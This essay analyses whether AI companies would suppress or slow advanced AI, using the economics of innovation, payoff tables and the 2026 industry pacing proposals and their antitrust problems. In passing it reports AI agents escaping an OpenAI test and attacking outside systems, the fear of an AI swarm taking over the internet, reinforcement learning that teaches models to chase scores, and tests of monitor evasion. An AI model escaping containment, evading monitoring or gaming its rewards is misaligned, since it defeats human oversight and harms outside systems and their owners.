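The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to an outsider. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its existing product, and a better product would earn 120 but cost 40 to develop. The monopolist would spend 40 to gain only 20, because the new profit would replace the old one, so it doesn't develop the product. An outsider who could take over the whole market would gain the full 120, so it would develop the product. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive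 the *replacement effect*.

The effect matters less for bigger inventions. If the new product would earn 10,000, the company would still gain 9,900 after giving up its old 100. Arrow proved more generally that when an invention cuts costs, an outsider always has more to gain from it than a monopolist, but the ratio between their gains shrinks as the saving grows. This weakens Goertzel's argument, because an AGI would be worth far more than any product on sale today. The prospect of losing old profits would hardly restrain a company that could build an AGI and charge for it. Profit would deter the company only if it expected to earn less afterwards than before, which is what Goertzel thought a singularity would bring.

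Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything in its market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. Suppose an entrant could also develop the product for 40, and would earn 60 by competing with the incumbent, whose profit would fall to 30. The entrant would gain 20, so it will develop the product unless the incumbent does first. The incumbent therefore develops it first, because that leaves it with 80 (120 − 40) instead of 30.

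The incumbent would also outbid the entrant for a patent on the product. The patent is worth 90 to the incumbent (120 − 30) and only 60 to the entrant. The incumbent can afford to pay more to keep the market to itself because a single seller earns 120, while two competing sellers earn 90 between them.

The incumbent could instead buy the entrant's project and shelve it. The entrant would want at least 20 for it, so the incumbent would keep at most 80, which is no better than developing the product itself. Shelving is more attractive when the project is more expensive to develop. If development cost 50, the entrant would sell for a little over 10, and the incumbent would keep almost 90, compared with 70 (120 − 50) if it developed the product itself. But if three rivals had similar projects and the incumbent had to buy them all, shelving would no longer have an advantage.

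Other economists soon found limits to Gilbert and Newbery's result. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that it depends on the winner being unable to sell the patent. If patents can be sold, an entrant who is better at research wins the race and can then sell to the incumbent. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* examines research whose success is uncertain. An incumbent then has a reason to go slowly, because it keeps its old profits until someone makes a breakthrough. For radical inventions, this can make the entrant more likely to invent first.

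### Drugs that companies bought and dropped

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for shelved projects in the drug industry, where public records show whether a project is still active even after its owner changes. They followed more than 16,000 projects that over 4,000 companies started in a period of about 25 years. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if it treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism as one of the buyer's drugs.

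Drug projects sold to a buyer with an overlapping drug were 23.4% less likely to continue than those sold to other buyers, though the two groups looked similar before the sale. The difference was concentrated where few other drugs competed and the buyer's patent had a long time left, which is when an incumbent has the most to lose. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which companies must notify the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

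Cunningham and colleagues checked several innocent explanations. Buyers might have kept the best of several projects, but the result held for acquired companies that had only one. Buyers might have wanted the scientists, but only 22% of the inventors went to work for them, and these inventors didn't become more productive. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They inferred the motive from the outcomes, since few companies would write such a plan down.

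The drug industry is a good place to suppress an invention, but killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a rival to shut down a competing project, had a small total effect. Without them, development across the industry would have been a little over 4% higher. Some of the projects might not have started if their founders hadn't hoped to sell to a big company.

A company can suppress a competing product by buying the rights to it, and antitrust enforcement can end the suppression. Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug with Acthar, which treats infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and didn't develop it. Rivals couldn't easily replace Synacthen, because a new drug takes years of trials. The FTC sued, and in 2017 Questcor's parent company agreed to pay $100 million and license Synacthen to another developer.

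### Light bulbs, answering machines and film

In the 1951 film *The Man in the White Suit*, textile companies and their workers turn on an inventor whose cloth never wears out. Clear real examples are harder to find, as Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) points out. The best known is the Phoebus cartel, which the main light-bulb makers, including Osram and Philips, formed in 1924. General Electric took part through foreign subsidiaries.

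The cartel divided up the world market and set a standard life of 1,000 hours for household bulbs, although bulbs could already last 2,500. Factories regularly sent samples to a laboratory in Switzerland and paid fines if the bulbs lasted too long or not long enough. The average life of a standard bulb fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in 1933–34, so households had to buy about 50% more bulbs for the same hours of light.

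The motive is disputed. A hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner, so a shorter-lived bulb may be cheaper to use. In 1951 a British commission doubted that the cartel had shortened the life of bulbs to sell more of them, according to Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*. But IEEE Spectrum's *The Story Behind the Story Behind the Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* recounts that the historian Markus Krajewski found letters and reports about the effort in Osram's records in Berlin. In a letter that Krajewski quotes, the head of Philips complained that some members were selling longer-lasting bulbs and hurting everybody's turnover, a complaint that is hard to explain if the members cared only about better light.

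The cartel depended on inspections, fines and patents. Today I Found Out's *The Great Light Bulb Conspiracy* notes that General Electric's basic patents expired in 1930, which let in outside competitors, and that antitrust lawsuits weakened the cartel further. The Second World War then made cooperation impossible. The letter from Philips shows that members were already testing the limits while the cartel was strong.

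Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, held back an invention on its own. By 1934 its engineer Clarence Hickman had a working answering machine that recorded on magnetized steel tape. The historian Mark Clark went through the company's papers and concluded in a 1993 article that managers kept such machines from the public because they feared people would use the telephone less if they might be recorded.

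AT&T could do this because it owned most of the network and forbade customers to connect other companies' equipment to it, a ban that federal regulators overturned in 1968. AT&T delayed this one use of magnetic recording in the United States, but it had no such power over the technology in general. German companies developed tape recorders in the 1930s, and American companies copied them after the war.

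Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera in 1975, when the company made most of its money from film. Kodak was slow to sell digital cameras, but it couldn't stop Japanese electronics companies from selling them. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, less than two months before Goertzel's post. Moving faster might not have saved it, because digital photography never brought Kodak the profits that film had. Of these cases, Kodak's is the closest to Goertzel's, because a new technology destroyed most of an industry's earnings and the industry's leader couldn't prevent it despite seeing it early.

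Researchers have found reluctance like Kodak's among makers of hard disks and of the optical equipment that prints computer chips, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The economist Mitsuru Igami estimated in 2017 that established hard-disk makers' fear of competing with their own products explained at least 57% of the innovation gap between them and newcomers. Many of the established companies waited even though they had lower costs and good reasons to move first.

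In AI, Google announced a conversational language model called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't release it to the public. OpenAI, which had no search business to protect, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a competing chatbot within ten weeks. Protecting its search advertising was probably only part of why Google waited, because it also had reason to worry about a chatbot's mistakes. But the sequence matches the theory's prediction that an incumbent will wait until an entrant moves.

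### A race that nobody wants to win alone

Each company that held an invention back had a legal right, a network or a cartel that kept rivals out. But many companies in several countries can build advanced AI. Suppose for simplicity that only two companies can, and that AI would destroy most of what they earn now. The table shows a firm's profit for each combination of choices.

| | Rival abstains | Rival develops |
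|---|---|---|
| Firm abstains | 100 | 10 |
| Firm develops | 120 | 40 |

If the rival holds back, the firm earns 120 by developing and 100 by holding back. If the rival develops, the firm earns 40 by developing and 10 by holding back. Developing is better either way. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both develop and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 100 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

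Several commenters on *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* raised this objection about competitors. One added that companies would have to race even if they disliked where it led.

However, the table leaves out Goertzel's main assumption, that money soon loses its value once anyone builds the technology. The table's winner collects 120, which assumes that money keeps its value. Under Goertzel's assumption, a developer earns 30 before money loses its value, and a firm that held back earns nothing.

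| | Rival abstains | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm abstains | 100 | 0 |
| Firm develops | 30 | 30 |

Now a firm does better to hold back if it is sure its rival will too. Both could therefore hold back for purely selfish reasons, without a contract or a conspiracy. This is the best argument that corporations will prevent a singularity, and a better answer to the commenters than Goertzel's own.

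A firm gains from abstaining only if its rival is likely enough to abstain too. If the rival develops the technology with probability q, abstaining earns 100 × (1 − q) on average, which is better than 30 only if q is below 70%. A firm may easily believe this about one rival. But with twelve rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of developing the technology, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will. A firm that wanted to abstain would then earn more on average by building the technology and collecting its 30.

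Firms will also abstain only if abstaining is worth something to them. A startup with no profits to protect earns nothing by holding back, so even a short-lived payoff of 30 is enough to make it develop. OpenAI and Anthropic were both in roughly this position when they started. Any firm that doesn't believe in the end of money will also think the first table applies, where it should develop whatever the others do. One such firm with enough computing power can therefore develop the technology even if all the others hold back.

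Shareholders might not want companies to hold back either, given Miller's argument that all investments would be worth the same in a world without money. To hold back, companies would need an agreement that each could trust, or a government that could bind them all.

### Owning the technology instead

A company that can't stop a technology can still try to control who uses it. The commenter Peter A expected rich owners to do this with AGI, and predicted that the first scientist to build one would get a visit and an offer impossible to refuse. This would be an acquisition like Questcor's, except that the buyer would use the invention.

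Another commenter expected a "closed-source singularity", in which companies would control technology that outsiders couldn't inspect. The reader who expected new companies to sell their own versions doubted that such "sandboxed singularities" would be popular.

Three months before Goertzel's post, the writer Peter Frase worked out where this might lead in his essay *Four Futures*. He imagines a society with almost free energy and the replicators of *Star Trek*, machines that produce any object at the press of a button. Nobody there needs to be poor. But if one company owned the rights to the replicator, it could license the machine to you, forbid you to use it to make another, and charge you a fee each time you used a design. In Frase's example, Captain Picard has to pay the pattern's owner for his Earl Grey tea.

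Frase calls this society *rentism*. Its owners no longer profit from employing workers but live on rents from patents and copyrights. These differ from ordinary property rights. If you sell a cup of coffee, you can't tell the buyer how to drink it, but the owner of a design can tell everyone else what they may do with their own copies. The scarcity is artificial, because the tea costs almost nothing to make and people pay for it only because the law makes them. In a later interview, Karlin's *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, Frase gave the present-day example of prescription drugs, some of which cost very little to produce but sell at enormous prices.

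Frase doesn't think the owners would be satisfied with having everything they could use. Hedge-fund managers who make a billion dollars in a year keep trying to make more, because money also brings status and power over other people. *The Comforts of Dystopia* (Frase, 2014) makes the stronger claim that a rich elite will do everything it can to keep the world from reaching leisure and abundance. This is close to the claim that corporations will prevent a singularity, but here rich people do the preventing, and they would block abundance while gladly accepting the technology.

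Rentism works only if people have money to pay the fees. Frase expects some jobs to survive for designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, though machines could take over many of those too. Suppose ten companies want to collect 100 in fees in total but pay out only 30 in wages. Apart from what the owners spend themselves, the other 70 has to come from somewhere else, such as a tax of 7 on each company that the government hands out to everyone. Each company then gets its 7 back in fees. But a company that dodges the tax saves 7 and loses only 0.7 in fees, because the lost spending is spread across all ten. Each owner therefore has a reason to dodge the tax and would lobby against it, even though the owners as a group would want it.

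Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots suggests that this problem is less serious than Frase thought, because companies can sell to one another. A company that licensed designs for mining robots might not need people to have money. The problem would still be serious for companies that sell to the public, such as one that licensed designs for tea.

AI models resemble Frase's replicator patterns in that they cost little to copy, and the leading companies keep their models secret and sell access. But only the markup over the cost of chips and electricity is artificial, and it is hard to maintain because secrecy prevents copying but doesn't stop rivals from building models that are just as good. With costs falling about 13-fold a year, a company that charges a dollar for something today may face a rival that can do it for 8 cents next year.

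Artificial scarcity would last longer if one company stayed far ahead, or if governments banned competing models. Phoebus had patents, and AT&T's equipment rules had official approval. Rentism would similarly require governments to enforce licenses almost everywhere, since a single country that tolerated free replicators could supply the rest. Frase therefore expects a lot of policing, and cites the music industry's lawsuits against people who downloaded songs.

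### What Goertzel has said since

Goertzel's later remarks are mostly about who will own AI. In early 2024 he told the journalist John Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that he expected AI to develop like the internet or the Linux operating system, which no single company controls. He said companies had to work with open networks or be left behind. He thought some would have a lot of power but didn't expect three of them to rule everything.

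He conceded that open code isn't enough. An algorithm fits in small files, but training a model close to the best of that time took enormous amounts of data and at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Big companies could safely publish their code, he said, partly because they knew how few people could use it. His own project, SingularityNET, was trying to persuade cryptocurrency miners to run AI on some of their machines. That could make computing available to many more people, but companies now sign computing contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, and a network of miners would have to be vast to compete.

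By the time Digital Disruption interviewed him for *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Goertzel believed humanity was close to AGI "due to corporate and government initiatives". He described the situation as an arms race. He worried less about a well-designed AGI turning on people than about somebody rich and powerful building the smartest one to advance their own interests. For example, a company that sells advertising wouldn't want its AI to be too understanding, because it might realize you would be better off not buying an advertised product.

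Goertzel still accused big companies of holding AI back, but by neglect. Nearly all of today's neural networks learn through *backpropagation*, which in its usual form adjusts the whole network at once. An alternative, *predictive coding*, can update parts of the network separately, which could let a system keep learning after its release. Goertzel said that papers in leading journals supported the idea, yet no big technology company had a group trying it on a large scale. Companies under pressure to deliver the next version of a product prefer to improve what already sells. He called this a classic innovator's dilemma, and it resembles what happened at Kodak.

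This kind of neglect is unlikely to delay a singularity for long. Goertzel expected the whole industry to adopt predictive coding once somebody made it work at scale, which his team was trying to do. Systems built around language models have also improved very quickly since the interview, so the neglected methods look less necessary.

He also thought nobody could stop people from creating decentralized AI, because it needs only computers, networks and electricity, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials. He acknowledged that Taiwan and South Korea make almost all of the most powerful chips, but thought their delicate political position prevented anyone from monopolizing the supply. This is the weakest part of his case, because a technology that depends on a few factories is easier to restrict than one anybody can build at home. A government with influence over those factories could limit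 who trains the largest models.

Goertzel runs a decentralized AI network, so he has reason to favor decentralization, but he was frank about its faults. In many decentralized organizations, members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, and two founders often hold most of the tokens. Goertzel called this "fake democracy". His own network also gives one vote per token. He considers that a bad way to guide the mind of an AGI, so he was setting up a separate network with one vote per person.

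Goertzel's 2012 prediction that large corporations would form a global "AI Nanny" conglomerate to slow progress has not come true, and he later described them as among the main reasons AGI is close. He could argue that most managers don't yet expect the end of money, but OpenAI warned its investors of that possibility and kept building.

Goertzel himself now sounds more willing to accept a guardian. He told Digital Disruption that people would almost inevitably choose to give a compassionate AGI some role in government, given the dangers of biological weapons and war. He compared this to how people look after the squirrels in Yellowstone Park, where they would step in if there were a plague but don't tell the squirrels which trees to climb. In the 2012 post, the guardian belonged to the corporations. One of his talks on Big Think's *Ben Goertzel* page is about a plan to stop "megacorps" from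 owning superintelligence.

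## When rival AI companies try to slow down together

Companies that can't risk holding back alone might still hold back together. Goertzel expected them to do it through an AI Nanny, a system somewhat smarter than people that would stop anyone from building a still smarter one. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace, the closest they have come to the resistance he predicted.

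### The design of the AI Nanny

Goertzel sketched the system in his 2011 essay. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which he counted as only mildly superhuman. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its builders would give it a fixed set of goals, including these:

- not to change its own goals, or quickly raise its own intelligence;
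- to prevent technologies that would threaten its work;
- to avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
- to help end disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers;
- to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel argued that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, while people become less able to watch for it. Nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly, but a Nanny looked much easier and could keep the world safe while researchers worked on the harder problem. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* records an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who thought that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. They have a point,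 because a system that controls the world's robots could do enormous harm if it misread its goals, and Goertzel conceded that there was no perfect way to specify them.

The Nanny that Goertzel later imagined corporations building couldn't have the same goals. A machine that ended the scarcity of housing and computers would ruin the firms that sell them, so a conglomerate trying to protect its profits would leave that goal out. It would probably also drop the 200-year limit, so that the Nanny's restrictions never expired. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, covers both a Nanny that holds off the singularity until people understand it better and one that holds it off forever, though in the essay he had called a permanent limit on new technology undesirable.

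Goertzel admitted that setting up a Nanny would take something like a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they do now.

### From a petition to a speed limit

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they didn't ask anybody to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff at Google and Meta.

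More than a thousand signatories wanted the option of slowing down, but they wrote that each company and country, including their own employers, is under intense pressure not to do so alone. Goertzel had expected people to go along with a singularity while corporations resisted it.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also cited the July incident in which AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked outside systems. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra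 year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside experts, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check what it does. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
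3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Elon Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", and by evening Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also endorsed the general idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman promised to let in evaluators too.

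Musk qualified his support. He said that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because AI helps to build its successors inside the companies, before any release.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said the limits should rise over time as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They thought even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it was too far beyond human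 understanding.

This proposal is the most like the AI Nanny, because it would hold AI to a modest lead over people until people were ready for more. But it has no equivalent of the Nanny to enforce the limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman didn't explain where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

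A few hours earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had instead called for legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to Diario TI, public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

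The waiting period would matter more as AI development got faster. If a new generation takes 12 months to develop, a 90-day wait extends that to about 15 months and slows progress by a fifth. If AI could develop each generation in a week, the wait would limit a company to about four generations a year. That would greatly slow an intelligence explosion without hindering ordinary research. Companies might try to avoid the wait by dividing one big improvement into several small ones, so its effect would depend heavily on how the law defined "much more capable".

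### Kaplan's objection to the yardstick

OpenAI wanted to base its limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives some of the figures Pachocki published on November 22 for models tested on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. With natural logarithms, this means its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. OpenAI's models began regularly solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 2.1 options.

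Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing figures for Anthropic's models and comparing perplexity with a broader score of what models can do. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his numbers for four of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

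A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable, because perplexity measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for completing tasks and can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity. Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He also expected companies to game the measure once it had consequences.

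Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that perplexity misses at least half of what makes models improve. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's figures come from private code, so outsiders can't check them.

Kaplan preferred a combination of measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before companies use new models internally. This combination would be harder to game but also harder to agree on. A simple limit on computing power would have problems too. By Kaplan's own figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the level at which California's AI safety law, SB 53, starts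 to apply to a model.

### What the companies slowed

OpenAI slowed down most clearly. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning and work on its next Astra model and slowed development more generally, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security. The two accounts may partly describe the same pause. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

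The pauses didn't stop OpenAI's progress for long. Its published figures show a large improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further improvement in a model it had not yet released.

Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

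Even if Anthropic had done no work for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of a year at double speed would have brought as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed, about 77% more than the year before. Both companies gave up something, but the industry was moving faster in November than when its leaders called for restraint.

The evaluators are also arriving, but with less access than Amodei first promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies aren't providing full employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that companies will keep control of outside audits until they settle and publish the measures they are committing to (Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

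### Why a promise needs a penalty

In the two-firm race in the previous section, a firm earns 20 more by developing AI than by abstaining if its rival abstains, and 30 more if its rival develops. A promise to abstain doesn't change those payoffs, but a penalty for developing would make abstaining the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as the penalty is above 30.

A smaller penalty might work if the firms trusted each other. With a penalty of 25, a firm whose rival abstains earns 100 by abstaining and 95 by developing. A firm whose rival develops earns 10 by abstaining and 15 by developing. A firm should therefore abstain only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to abstain too. In the race that assumes money soon becomes worthless, firms might abstain even with no penalty, but they would still need a penalty above 30 to abstain whatever their rivals did.

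The penalty also has to be larger when cheating is harder to detect. If inspectors catch only half of the firms that break the agreement, the penalty must be above 60, and if they catch one in ten, it must be above 300. Embedded evaluators could therefore greatly reduce the penalty needed to enforce an agreement, even though they can't punish anyone. The Phoebus light-bulb cartel needed both a laboratory to test bulbs and fines to punish violations.

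The proposal from Altman and Brockman has neither. OpenAI presented its September pause as a reason for common standards, since a company that slows down alone bears the cost and can't tell whether its rivals are being as careful. Publishing perplexity figures helps companies check on each other a little, but a company that sees a rival cheating can respond only by speeding up again. A penalty that applied to only some competitors would also put those that obeyed at a disadvantage. A firm that abstained while a rival outside the agreement developed AI would earn 10 instead of 40, and the technology would arrive anyway.

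### Why American law may forbid the agreement

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that they accept no justification for them.

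The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less capable products, or produce them later. Good intentions might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which the firm discusses, the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

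Companies could reduce the legal risk by doing safety research together while each set its own timetable. But each could then speed up whenever it liked, so they would be racing again. An existing law gives partial protection to companies that cooperate on research, but it is poorly suited to an agreement to do less research.

Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in September and suggested that the government could mediate or waive the rules. A law that set the same limits for everyone would also avoid the problem, and American companies can legally lobby together for one. The agreement between companies that OpenAI proposed in November would be much more open to an antitrust challenge. Altman had said in September that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption to act on safety. That is true if OpenAI pauses on its own, but less clearly true if it agrees to a joint limit with other companies.

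Critics see the request for an exemption as self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies would write the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that refusing would show they only wanted *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

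By Sacks's test, the charge is only partly right. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself or letting in inspectors, and both companies did some of each. But their pauses were short, and a company that used the law as an excuse might behave similarly. The exemption's terms would be better evidence. An exemption that allowed companies to agree only on published safety thresholds, with a government official in the room, would give them little chance to divide up customers or keep out rivals.

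### The pressure to keep going

Anthropic's prospectus is blunter than its chief executive's essays. According to Mowshowitz's reading on thezvi, the company commits to embedded evaluators but expects the rest of its pacing plan to work only across the whole industry. Slowing down alone would also conflict with its business plan, which depends on using AI to improve AI. After the White House reached a superintelligence agreement with AI companies in the fall, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin.

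Anthropic's bills also make a long slowdown hard. Its cloud agreements, most of which it can't cancel, come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year if the payments are spread evenly, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could easily afford six weeks of those payments, roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. Losing customers to a faster rival for a year would be much more serious.

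The AI industry's political spending supports both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei promised substantial money for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses.

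Someone can consistently oppose a patchwork of state laws and support a single industry standard, as Brockman seems to. But a company that writes its own standard can choose one that is easy for it to meet. According to Calvin's list, which thezvi quotes, a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. In his November essay, Amodei argued instead that federal rules should mostly be a minimum and that states should be free to go further.

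Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has been friendlier to voluntary measures. In the White House agreement, companies promised to develop safety standards, and the administration advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The administration also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Chinese critics, however, described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly.

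Competition with China limits how long American companies can slow down. Amodei wrote that if they give up more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. With a nine-month lead, American companies could work at half speed for 18 months before Chinese companies working at full speed caught up. Amodei wants to extend the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that Chinese companies would push the technology much further once they caught up. If so, American companies have more time to slow down than they admit.

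### Governments as the likelier brake

Unlike companies, governments can impose a penalty above 30, inspect every company in the country, and set limits without breaking antitrust law. In 2012, Raven, one of Goertzel's readers, already considered governments the larger obstacle to a singularity.

Politicians now have more reason to try to restrict AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. The Democrats' victories in the November elections could bring stricter oversight and perhaps a Senate committee on AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, though Trump opposes broad restrictions. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested that governments could limit AI companies' access to electricity and water, which would be much easier to police than model training.

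In his June essay, Amodei proposed that the government regulate the most powerful models as it regulates aircraft, with independent tests and the power to block a release. He also compared politics to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and at the current rate of progress a model covered by a bill would be long out of date by then.

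Governments are also racing each other. A country deciding whether to hold back AI while a rival develops it faces much the same choice as the firms, and no authority above both countries can fine it. Governments are still more likely than companies to slow AI, because they can stop companies at home and they answer to voters, many of whom are worried about AI. But without an agreement with other countries, a government can't do much more than delay a singularity.

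### Safety, competition or money

The companies say they want to slow down for safety, and none of the 2026 proposals mentions the survival of money. But an executive might have several motives, and a company that wanted to keep rivals out would also talk about safety. The three explanations lead to different predictions about what companies will do.

| What to watch | If the motive is safety | If it is protection from rivals | If it is Goertzel's |
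|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power during a slowdown | More goes to safety research | Companies keep developing in private | Companies cut AI development altogether |
| Who faces the strictest rules | Whoever has the most dangerous models | Newcomers and makers of open models | Everyone, including the leading companies |
| What happens when safeguards work | Companies ask to lift the limits | Licenses and other barriers remain | The limits remain, even for safe AI |
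| Safe technology that makes goods almost free | Companies welcome it | Companies want to own it | Companies oppose it |

Anthropic has published a baseline for the first of these tests. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. Moving a tenth of the rest would raise that to about 15%. If Anthropic slows down and the figure hardly changes, it will be hard to believe that the company wanted the time for safety work. At about the same time, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, so Anthropic isn't cutting AI development altogether.

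The evidence on who the rules would favor is mixed. A limit on perplexity would constrain the leaders first and give companies further behind time to catch up, so it would be an odd choice for a company trying to keep rivals out. But the cost of evaluators and audits would be harder for a small company to bear than for OpenAI, and Amodei's proposals on chips and copying would hold back Chinese competitors whatever their safety record. His national-security argument for those measures may be sincere, but they would help Anthropic's business either way.

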